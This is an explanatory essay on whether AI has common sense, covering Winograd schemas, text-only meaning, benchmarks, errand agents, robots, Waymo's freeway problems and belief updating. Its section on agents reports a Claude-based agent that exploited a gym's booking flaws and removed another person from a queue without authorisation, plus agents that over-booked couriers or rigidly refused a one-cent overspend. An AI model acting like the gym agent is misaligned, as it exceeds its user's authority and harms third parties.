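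Each schema mentions two things, uses a pronoun that could stand for either, and contains one word that flips the answer when another replaces it. Levesque and his colleagues wrote the schemas by hand and tried to exclude any that a program could solve from the words alone. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant would not qualify, since pills can't be pregnant. Swapping the one word produces a pair of sentences with opposite answers, so a program that always picks whatever the sentence mentions first scores 50%, the same as guessing. When David Bender gave the test to ordinary readers in 2015, they scored about 92%.

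For years programs did no better than chance on the Winograd Schema Challenge. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original 285 examples scored 57.1% in 2018. A year later RoBERTa, a Facebook language model that researchers had trained further on similar problems, scored 90.1%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues conceded that programs had beaten the test. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop it.

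RoBERTa's extra training came from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 problems that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published in 2019. Paid online workers wrote the sentences in pairs, and others checked that people agreed on the answers. The researchers then looked for wording that gave away the answer. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can work out that "they" refers to the lions without understanding the sentence, because "predators" appears near "lions" far more often than near "zebras".

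To find such problems automatically, the team used a language model to convert every sentence into a list of numbers, then trained many very simple classifiers on random samples of the lists. These classifiers were too simple to reason about the situations described, so if they kept guessing the answer to a problem they hadn't seen, the wording gave it away, and the team removed the problem. About 12,000 problems remained, and the test questions came from those. People scored 94% on them, while the best systems of 2019 scored between 59% and 79%, depending on how many training problems they had received. By 2022, a Google model called ST-MoE had reached 96%.

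Many researchers still doubted that the models understood the sentences. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model solved both sentences of a pair, and scores fell sharply. Anyone who knows why a trophy won't fit into a suitcase should solve both, so a model that solves only one is probably relying on something else. They also suspected that the models had learned to solve these problems from thousands of practice examples, rather than already having the common sense to do so. The original schemas had also been on the web for years, so they could have been in the models' training data.

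*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* compares this with the Turing test, which also had weaknesses that a program could exploit without having the intelligence the test was meant to detect. Some researchers have proposed making the test-taker choose or write an explanation as well. That makes good questions harder to write, and free-form explanations are harder to grade.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

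Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, offered a more general reason for doubt in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. By "meaning" they mean the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to get across by using it. Those intentions concern things outside language. Someone who asks you to shut the window cares about the window. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

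1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A system trained only on text receives only form. It never meets the speakers' intentions or the things they talk about.
3. A learner can work out a relation only if its data carry enough information about both sides.
4. Text alone doesn't carry enough information about the side that lies outside language.

So a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. The definition in the first premise is open to dispute, but most of the empirical argument has been about the fourth premise, which Bender and Koller support with a story.

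Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is superb at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it sends back praise, because B used to praise her inventions. She takes this as an opinion about her catapult, though the octopus has no idea what a coconut is. Bender and Koller think people likewise supply the meaning themselves when they talk to a language model. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and needs to know quickly how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't help, because it would have to know what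 sticks and bears are like, and it didn't learn that from the old messages.

Bender and Koller gave a version of the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it produced nonsense. Current models give sensible advice about bears. A defender of the argument can reply that the octopus has now read more telegrams, including some from people who survived bears. That is a fair reply about meaning, but it abandons the prediction that the octopus would fail to help A with the bear. If an octopus that has read enough telegrams can get A safely through most emergencies, its lack of understanding is no longer a reason to expect AI to remain a tool.

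### Replies to Bender and Koller

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill dispute the first premise. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. People understand "unicorn" without having seen one, and people blind from birth know that orange is closer to red than to blue. If meaning consists largely of these relations, then a system whose internal states are related to one another in the right way has much of it, and text contains plenty of evidence about those relations.

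An obvious objection comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never connects a word to the thing it names, such as a horse. Piantadosi and Hill would answer that people connect only some of their words directly to the world and learn the rest through other words. But a model trained only on text has no words connected directly to the world.

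The second premise is no longer true of current systems, though. The leading models train on images as well as text, and developers also train them on the results of actions, for example by running programs a model writes and rewarding it when they work. Bender and Koller restricted their claim to training on form alone. They illustrated it with a learner that sees a vast amount of Java code but never sees any of it run, and they allowed that tests pairing a program with its expected output would add information about meaning. So by their standard, a coding model that gets its programs run thousands of times has some access to what code means. It has had no comparable practice with physical objects such as coconuts, or with everyday situations such as being late to collect a child. This may partly explain why models are much better at programming than at running errands, although programming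 also has far more written examples to learn from.

William Merrill and colleagues formalized the point about tests in 2021. They imagined a learner that can check whether any two expressions have the same value, as a programmer does by writing an assertion into the code. They proved that if every expression keeps its value wherever it appears, the learner can work out enough to imitate understanding of the whole language. If an expression's value can change with context, there are languages for which no procedure can do this. Human languages have many such expressions, including "it". The proof shows that the fourth premise can be true of some languages and false of others. It covers worst cases in artificial languages, so it doesn't rule out learning English well enough in practice.

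The most direct evidence against the fourth premise comes from looking inside networks. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on records of the board game Othello. Each record was only a list of moves, such as C4 or E3, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, about 99.99% of the moves it produced were legal. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong less than 2% of the time.

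A probe might pick up a pattern that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity, in effect flipping a disc on its internal board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. When the researchers left a quarter of all possible openings out of training, it still played legally from those openings, so it hadn't memorised the games. The network had learned to represent the board from the symbols for moves alone.

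Othello is a very favourable case, since the moves determine the board completely. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested a messier case by training a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. It gave nearly perfect directions on ordinary routes, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers was inaccurate, with streets that don't exist and flyovers crossing over other roads. Closing 1% of the streets cut the model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

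Together, these experiments are strong evidence that a network can learn something from text about what the text describes. The accuracy of what it learns seems to depend on the subject and the training. A passenger would notice errors only when a road was closed, which is a good reason to test models on unusual situations.

### Everyday reasoning in 2026

Test builders have tried for years to write questions that people answer easily and models get wrong. HellaSwag, a test from 2019, involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as someone washing a dog. People scored above 95% and the best model below 50%. Four years later, GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

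SimpleBench, which came out in 2024, stayed difficult for AI models for only about two years. It has 213 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations, and trick wording, each with six options. In one published example, someone drops ice cubes into a frying pan minute by minute while an egg cooks. The question gives enough numbers to set up an equation, then asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is none, because they have melted. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers every question five times, with a standard prompt to pick the most realistic answer.

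In late 2025 the SimpleBench team listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the lead with 76.4%, up from 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview a year earlier. Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark leaders in a newsletter, recorded Claude Fable 5 taking first place with 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives the leaderboard as it stood on 8 September 2026:

| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
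| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| People (nine participants) | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |

The SimpleBench team's introduction to the benchmark still ranks people above every model, but it lists a top score of 81.9%, so it predates the newer results.

The three-point lead is too small to mean much. The nine participants answered 25 questions each, so the margin of error on their 225 answers is about five points either way, even ignoring differences between individuals. They were also native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they don't represent people in general. The best models and ordinary people score about the same on this test. The claim that AI can't answer simple questions about everyday life was well supported in 2024, but it no longer is.

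SimpleBench doesn't test whether a model will notice melting ice when nobody has told it to be realistic. A person taking the test soon realizes that the questions contain traps, and the prompt gives the model a similar hint. Real requests come with no such hint, and they are usually mixed in with other things the model has to deal with.

### Three ways to get a request wrong

An AI assistant can misunderstand what the words in a sentence refer to. It can understand the words but miss a requirement that the person left unstated because any adult would take it for granted. Or it can know all the relevant facts but misjudge how much each one matters to the person asking. People tend to call all of these a lack of common sense, but some are easier for a user to prevent than others.

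Judging by the Winograd scores, misreading is now the rarest of the three in short requests, but it reappears in longer jobs. Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo who now runs a personal-assistant company called Dazzle AI, described one case to CNBC in autumn 2026, and Internetua, a Ukrainian news site, reported it in detail. A customer was using Dazzle for several home repairs at once, including a new roof, a broken window and the purchase of a glass tabletop. The agent confused the two kinds of glass and began working out whether the tabletop would fit in the window. Dazzle's software flagged the task and passed it to a human worker, who sorted it out within seconds. Mayer thought the agent would otherwise have used a ridiculous amount of computing and might never have found a good answer.

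The mistake is close to a Winograd schema, because a word could apply to either of two objects and the agent had to use knowledge of what windows and tables are for to tell which was meant. But a current model would almost certainly answer correctly if asked directly whether a tabletop belongs in a window frame, so the agent probably had the knowledge and failed to apply it while handling three projects. McCarthy's complaint about MYCIN was different, since MYCIN had no facts about death or hospitals.

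Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked a WhatsApp assistant called Faff to book a courier. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* reports that he ended up with bookings on three platforms, a delayed refund and a delivery man begging him to stop the AI from phoning every minute. Sanjeed hadn't said that he wanted only one courier or that the courier should be left alone to do his job, but a new office assistant wouldn't have needed to be told. Agents also overlooked a child's school pick-up in 79.5% of cases on ShellBench, a test of personal errands, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

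A user can fix this sort of failure by adding one sentence to her request, but she usually learns which sentence was missing only after the agent has acted. Developers can help by having the agent check its plan with her first, though an agent that asks about everything saves her very little time.

Misjudging what matters is harder to prevent. PYMNTS's *MIT Looks at How AI Agents Can Learn to Reason Like Humans* describes a small dilemma that Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo, Sinan Aral and Harang Ju gave to people and models. You are asked to buy flour for a friend's birthday cake and spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people, 92% bought it, while the models of early 2025 refused, over thousands of runs. The models had read the limit correctly, but they treated staying within it as more important than getting flour for the cake.

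A rule that allows small overspending wouldn't solve the problem, because an extra cent on every item would add up to a large sum for a buyer like Walmart. Adding rules for other buyers leads to the regress that Dreyfus described. Training worked better. When the researchers trained models on the reasoning people gave, the models became more flexible about exceptions, including in hiring and customer service. So the inflexibility was at least partly learned, and different training could change it.

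Agents can also err in the opposite direction from the flour-buying models, which stuck too closely to an instruction. An Australian man asked his agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* reports that it exploited flaws in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened, and removed a person who was ahead of him in the queue, none of which he had authorised. The agent treated his instruction as more important than the gym, the other customers and his reputation. Finding a flaw in booking software takes a fairly good grasp of the situation, so doubts about how developers control agents are as relevant here as doubts about what agents understand. With either kind of error, the owner can't leave the agent to run the errand unsupervised.

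### Why assistant companies hire people

Besides Dazzle, CNBC's report covered Duckbill and Wajo, which also pass work from AI agents to people. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian summary whose title means "There may still be a person behind your AI agent", lists common sense, phone calls and real-world judgement as things agents struggle with. Dazzle uses leading models to find roofers and has people check the suggestions. Duckbill breaks a job into pieces small enough for an average adult to do reliably, then tracks the result. Wajo's staff make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors.

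Mayer's story suggests that AI lacks common sense, but most of the other reasons for calling in a person have nothing to do with understanding. A better understanding of human affairs won't get an agent past a CAPTCHA if the website's owner wants it kept out. In CBS News's *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, Wajo says its human assistants step in when an institution has no website or blocks agents. Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned agents from carrying out transactions for customers. The economist Neale Mahoney thinks companies have a financial motive, since agents claim the refunds that tired customers let go.

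Some of the witnesses also have something to sell. Meghan Joyce runs Duckbill, which supplies people to do tasks for AI agents. She told CNBC that people still beat AI at tasks that need real-world judgement and that makers of consumer assistants will have to bring people in. In *The Human API*, Duckbill advertises trained operators whom a software agent can call much like any other program, and claims that they finish 96% of multi-step tasks. Elsewhere on its website, Duckbill says it gives each task to the cheapest model or person able to do it, so it may hand a task to a person only because the person costs less. Joyce could still be right, and Mayer, whose own company pays for human checking, has less reason to exaggerate the need for it.

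AI agents do complete errands for customers. Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco, told CBS News that Wajo's agent had returned her online purchases and recovered $250. In The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, a reviewer asked Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots to get a table at a twelve-seat restaurant in Oakland where he had never managed to book one. Both failed repeatedly before dots reached the confirmation screen for a table in late November. Getting that far depended more on repeated attempts, which software can easily make, than on common sense.

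Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* cites a Reuters report that Meta, in a trial covering half of its employees, let human contractors take over some of the phone calls made by its AI, Muse. One employee had complained that an insurance company kept hanging up when it realised the caller was an AI. According to an internal post, human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time and Muse did worse. But Muse's failures include all hang-ups as well as any calls in which it misunderstood the other person. To measure how much of the gap comes from poor understanding, Meta would have to compare only calls in which the other person stayed on the line.

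## Does AI see and handle the physical world with common sense?

Unlike agents that book couriers and restaurants by text and phone, robots and driverless cars sense the world through cameras and act on it through motors. They have to do more than identify the objects in view. Suppose a toddler is reaching for a mug of tea near the edge of a table. A program that correctly labels the child, the mug and the table must also work out that she can reach the mug, that the tea will land on her if she pulls it, and that the mug should be moved. By 2015, software could label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, about as accurately as people could. Working out which actions are possible in a scene, what will happen next and what to do about it has taken much longer.

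### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already do well at draughts and on intelligence tests, but nobody could get one to see and move as well as a one-year-old. He explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and running for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those abilities until they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, so people are still rather bad at it and machines can match them more easily. Seeing and moving are also hard to capture in hand-written rules, as Dreyfus had argued.

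A common objection is that the pattern partly reflects which tasks researchers choose to study. Researchers don't publish papers on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling whether a light is on, and few spend a career on tasks that defeat both, such as predicting the date of the next big earthquake. The remaining tasks are those on which people and machines differ, and among those, whatever is easy for one will tend to be hard for the other, regardless of evolution. Settling the matter would require a fair sample of all tasks, and it isn't clear what that would be.

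Another possible explanation is a lack of training data. The web holds an enormous amount of text but almost no recordings of what fingers feel as they unscrew a jar. If missing data is the main cause, the gap should shrink as developers collect recordings, or as models learn to apply what they know from elsewhere. The evolutionary explanation doesn't help predict when machines might catch up.

### From pictures to movements

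A language model that accepts images typically cuts each one into a grid of small squares. A separate network turns each square into a list of numbers, which the model processes in its context window alongside the lists that stand for words. Much of what the model learns about pictures comes from captions, which usually just name what is in the picture. Someone might write "dog on a beach", but hardly anyone would add that the dog is too big to fit under the deckchair.

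In 2024, Xingyu Fu and colleagues published BLINK, an early test made up of visual questions that people can answer almost at a glance, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People scored 95.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 51.3%, while guessing would have scored about 38%. A year later, Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta showed models pairs of short videos in which one video showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People were nearly perfect at spotting the impossible video, while most models did no better than chance.

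Those scores are now out of date. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* still described images as a traditional weak spot of the leading models in June 2026, but progress since then has been fast. Between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, released within months of each other, accuracy on a test of reading charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4%. Reading charts doesn't test whether a model understands how objects move, though, so robots now provide better evidence about physical common sense.

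Most recent robot-control models are vision-language-action models. They take camera images and an instruction like "put the plate on the stove", and output a short sequence of arm and gripper movements before taking in new images. They learn from demonstrations, usually recordings of people steering the robot by remote control. World-action models are similar, but also learn to predict how the scene will change. Both react quickly, but neither has the general knowledge of a large language model. Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind therefore use a language model to plan and a vision-language-action model to carry out each step.

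### Butter-Bench

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, tested the planner separately from dexterity by using a robot with no arms. The robot, a TurtleBot 4, was a wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The language model chose from simple commands such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on a map, taking a photograph, sending a message and waiting. The overall task was to pass someone the butter.

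Each of six models tried each task five times. For comparison, three people used a web page to steer the same robot, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout in advance.

| Task | What the robot had to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drive to the exit and find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Infer | Say which package probably holds butter, from a note about keeping it cold | 80% | 100% |
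| Absence | Notice that the recipient has left his usual place, and ask or look for him | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until he confirms that he has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in steps of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Whole job | Collect the butter, deliver it and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%, while people scored 95%. A Google model with extra training for robotics scored only 27%, so that training did not close the gap with people.

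The failures had little to do with recognising objects. Every model delivered butter to an empty spot without remarking that nobody was there. Grok 4 announced one delivery and set off for its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 picked out the right bag and turned to get a better view, but then turned back too far, lost its bearings and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues scored this as a failure, but admit that trying to get a closer look was sensible. They attribute Claude's 60% in the planning task to luck, because it kept choosing points in a straight line through walls until the robot happened to drift around the corner.

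The models also tried to drive down stairs until the researchers mentioned that the robot had wheels. Even then, one model went to photograph some stairs as a warning to others, misjudged the distance and drove the robot off the edge.

Thirty attempts per model in one building are too few to rank the models, but the gap between the models and people is far too wide to be due to chance. But all six models came out in 2025, so the 40% describes AI only as of that autumn.

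### Robots in 2026

In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues) reported that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly. On simulated kitchen tasks, where the model had to choose each small movement of an arm from camera images, the best model completed 5.5% and several completed none. In November, researchers at Apple reported a seemingly contradictory result, in which a model commanding a real arm succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts.

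In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a robot arm through a harness that let the model see camera images, run code and control the arm's motion. The harness had no ready-made routines for grasping or placing, and the model received no demonstrations. On the same twelve tasks, a leading world-action model succeeded 49 times and a leading vision-language-action model 30 times.

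The agent's methods matter more here than its success rate. When it was told to put a bowl on a plate, the bowl was upside down on a bin and too wide for the gripper. The agent slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge so it dropped onto the plate. When a mustard bottle was four centimetres out of reach, the agent used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle towards itself. It also covered several cubes with cups and then lifted the right cup to reveal the yellow cube. It succeeded at this nine times out of nine, while both specialist models failed every time. All of this depends on seeing what actions a scene makes possible, which the Butter-Bench models were so bad at.

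The comparison somewhat favors the agent, because it could reset the arm after a collision and continue, while a collision that stopped the arm ended the attempt for the specialist models. Without resets, the agent succeeded 94 times, still nearly twice as often as the best specialist.

Newer models account for part of the difference from July. In a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 82.8% with the Apple harness, while Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about a year earlier, scored 35.2%. Opus 5.5 fell to 36.8% when the researchers replaced the camera images with written descriptions, so it was using a lot of visual information that the descriptions left out. The rest of the difference comes from the harness. Berman and colleagues had the model issue every small movement itself, whereas Apple's harness let it write a program for a whole manoeuvre and leave the arm's exact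 path to conventional motion-planning software.

The general model also handled vague instructions better. When the Apple agent ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, its success rate varied by only about three percentage points between vague and specific instructions, while vague instructions cut the world-action model's rate from 42.9% to 28.4%. This is a practical advantage because people often give vague instructions. It also suggests that knowledge from text carries over to physical work, and that robots can improve substantially without vast numbers of recorded demonstrations.

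AI models still struggle with fast movement. The Apple agent took 280 seconds on average to finish a task, and for 211 of those the arm stood still while the model reasoned. It took 94 seconds to put a Rubik's cube to the left of a bowl, compared with 20 for the world-action model, which was just as reliable at that task. Such delays are only an annoyance with an arm on a table, but they would make a legged robot fall over. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing one in real time takes about 83 corrections a second, while a language model manages less than one. Even when they paused the simulation to give the models time to respond, no model got a humanoid robot up off the floor. In a separate experiment with a robot dog, Anthropic found that its latest models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely. Moravec's observation has held up much better for movement than for perception.

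### RoboDojo

In July 2026 a large group of universities introduced *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a harder test of robot arms. It sets 42 tasks for a simulated robot with two arms and 18 for real robots. Some require precision, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes. Others require memory, such as one in which an object disappears along a conveyor belt and the robot later has to pick out another of the same kind.

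The best of 30 robot-control models trained and tested in one study succeeded in 8.8% of simulated attempts, against 76% for expert human operators. On real robots, the best model succeeded in 12.8% of attempts and the operators in 100%. Scores fell sharply when the lighting, background and clutter changed, and the overall leader's score in those tests dropped from 22 points to under 2. A person who can stack bowls on a wooden table can also do it on a tablecloth, so these models had learned something much narrower than the skill of stacking bowls.

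Four months later the simulated half of the benchmark looked very different.

| Test-taker | Result on the simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| Best robot-control model, July 2026 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Apple's harness, no practice | 26.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, run by Anthropic | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, run by Anthropic | 39.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, run by Anthropic | 64.9% |
| Top of the public leaderboard, 6 November 2026 | 68.9% |
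| Expert human operators | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Apple's harness, after practice | 84.1% |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the company's own results but doesn't specify whether they count only finished tasks or give credit for partial progress. This may partly explain why Opus 5.5 scored higher in Anthropic's tests than in Apple's. The jump from 27.6% for Fable 5.1 to 64.9% for Fable 5.2 is hard to attribute to different testing methods, since Anthropic tested both models.

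The agent reached 84.1% after practising each task up to 48 times, keeping notes and code between attempts, and Bagherieh and colleagues used the best of five practice runs. The people it seems to beat scored 76%, but they were controlling two simulated arms through a virtual-reality headset. Their score reflects the awkwardness of that arrangement as well as the difficulty of the tasks, and similar operators never failed on real robots. The result shows that a general model can become reliable at many fiddly tasks without any new training, but not that AI is handier than a person.

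Anthropic also had Fable 5.2 control physical robots, including on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the launch announcement, which describes a video of robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture of a robot. A company's launch video shows that a task is possible, but not how many attempts it took.

All these robots worked in laboratories, offices or simulators, with researchers nearby to reset the scene. None had to work for a month in an unfamiliar home kitchen, where the butter may be behind the milk and a cat may be lying on the worktop. Brooks's prediction about a robot that can get around almost any American home remained open in mid-2026, since it can't be resolved by a laboratory arm that waits several minutes between starting and finishing a simple chore.

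### Waymo's two records

Driverless cars have spent years on public roads, so they show how AI handles situations that nobody arranged for it. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), they were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

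An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and left out the minor scrapes that companies must report but ordinary motorists usually don't. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the advantage varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was slightly higher than the human one.

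The comparison isn't perfectly fair to human drivers. Their average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, and a sober, attentive driver would do better. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars kept to slower roads. Correcting for these differences might shrink Waymo's advantage but is unlikely to remove it.

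Waymo's freeway record is much worse. The company began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, Elliot Slade was on Highway 101 when his Waymo drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up, and a highway patrol car soon pursued it. Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life* gives his account and reports that Waymo recorded seven incidents on Bay Area roads in one day that month. The company recalled the software in nearly 4,000 cars, stopped its freeway rides and brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on the same highway. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

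Six days after the closure incident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its statement, quoted in Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), calls the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo told Sataua that there had been no injuries or collisions.

For that reason alone, the November incidents wouldn't have changed the injury figures, which also stop in June. Even if such incidents did cause injuries, they might barely change the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have one injury crash per million miles on every kind of road. A driverless car has 0.17 per million on ordinary roads, but on one mile in 10,000 it meets something it badly misjudges, and its rate on those miles is 100 per million. Its overall rate is then 0.9999 × 0.17 +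 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.18. That is 82% below the human rate, the same as Waymo's headline figure, even though the car is a hundred times as dangerous as a person in those rare situations.

Human drivers also make mistakes in road works, but their mistakes vary from driver to driver. Waymo's cars share their software, so a situation that one car mishandles can be mishandled by the next, and three cars can enter the same closure. The problem is worse at high speed. On a city street, a car that can't interpret the scene can stop and request help from Waymo's remote staff. At 65 miles per hour it covers about 29 metres every second, and stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous.

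Cones and flashing lights are fairly easy to recognise, so a failure to see them probably doesn't fully explain Waymo's mistakes. A person who sees an unfamiliar arrangement of cones still knows that someone put them there to keep cars out and that workers may be behind them. A driver who sees patrol cars weaving slowly across every lane will guess that the police want everyone to stay back. Waymo's software either didn't make these inferences or gave them too little weight. It had plenty of practice with pedestrians and junctions, but far less with workers and police changing where cars can go.

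A Waymo car is an agent in a narrow field. Whether or not it has common sense, it does most of the driving that a city taxi driver does, and does it more safely than the average person. Common sense matters most where the surroundings change in ways that training didn't cover.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes so often that older miles may be poor evidence of how today's cars perform. Mileage is even weaker evidence for construction zones. California will keep its ban until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to road works and emergency vehicles, and another hundred million miles on city streets would do little to show that. Waymo needs many drives through different kinds of closures, and it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

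## Can AI act on large, changing and incomplete information?

Driverless cars struggle with road works partly because the road has changed since it was last mapped. Personal assistants and office workers face the same problem in emails, calendars and spreadsheets. Size, change and missing facts each make acting on information hard for a different reason, although the forecast that AI will remain a tool treats them as a single obstacle.

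The amount of information is a problem because an agent can't look at all of it before deciding. Someone's computer may hold thousands of emails and bank transactions, which is more than anyone would pay a model to read to arrange one dinner. The agent has to guess where the relevant facts are, and if it stops searching too soon, nothing on the screen shows what it missed.

Change is a problem because a record looks the same after it goes out of date. A saved web page still shows a restaurant's usual opening hours on the evening the restaurant closes for a party. The agent has to work out which of two records is newer, whether the newer one replaces the older or only adds to it, and what may have happened since. The agent's own actions also change things. If it frees up Tuesday by moving a meeting to Wednesday, Wednesday's schedule may no longer work.

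Missing facts cause trouble even in a short, up-to-date file. If nobody wrote down that a guest is allergic to sesame, a larger context window won't help. The agent has to notice the gap and then guess, ask, look somewhere else or choose a plan that works either way.

### Beliefs and how to update them

There is a standard mathematical description of a decision maker who can't see everything, the partially observable Markov decision process. Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra brought it into AI from operations research in an influential 1998 paper. It consists of:

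- states, the ways the world might be (the restaurant is open, the restaurant is closed)
- actions (search the inbox, phone the restaurant, set off)
- transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a), the chance that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s
- observations (an email about a private party, or no such email)
- observation probabilities, O(o | s′, a), the chance of observing o after action a if the world is now in state s′
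- rewards or costs for each action in each state

Partial observability means that the agent receives observations but never sees the state itself. The best it can do is keep a belief, b, which gives every state a probability. After each action and observation, it replaces b with a new belief, b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × [Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)] ÷ P(o)

The sum over all the old states s updates the old belief to account for possible changes. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

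Suppose an assistant starts with a probability of 0.10 that a restaurant is closed tonight. It searches the inbox and finds an email about a private hire. It would find such an email with probability 0.95 if the restaurant were closed and 0.01 if it were open (the party might have taken only one room). The search doesn't change whether the restaurant is closed, so the sum is just the old belief, 0.10 for closed and 0.90 for open. Multiplying by the probabilities of finding the email gives 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 for closed and 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 for open. Dividing 0.095 by their total, 0.104, gives a probability of about 0.91 that the restaurant is closed.

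The transition probabilities account for change. If one private hire in twenty falls through during the afternoon, the probability that the restaurant is closed drops to 0.95 × 0.913 ≈ 0.87 by evening.

The size of the inbox matters most when the search finds nothing. If the assistant reads the whole inbox and there is no such email, the probability of closure drops from 0.10 to about 0.006. If it has read only half the inbox, the probability drops only to about 0.055, because the email could be in the other half. An agent that loses track of how much it has searched will be too confident that there is no closure.

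The rule can't supply common sense, because it only moves probability between the listed states. A possibility that nobody listed stays at zero whatever the agent observes. An assistant that never considers that a restaurant might have two branches can read every email correctly and still send four people to the wrong branch. Deciding which states to list is close to the judgement of relevance that Dreyfus thought rules could never make.

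Nobody applies the rule exactly to real life, either. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion possible states. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan is, in general, in a class of problems that hardly anyone expects to have a fast solution method. People face the same difficulty, so it is no reason to expect AI in particular to fail.

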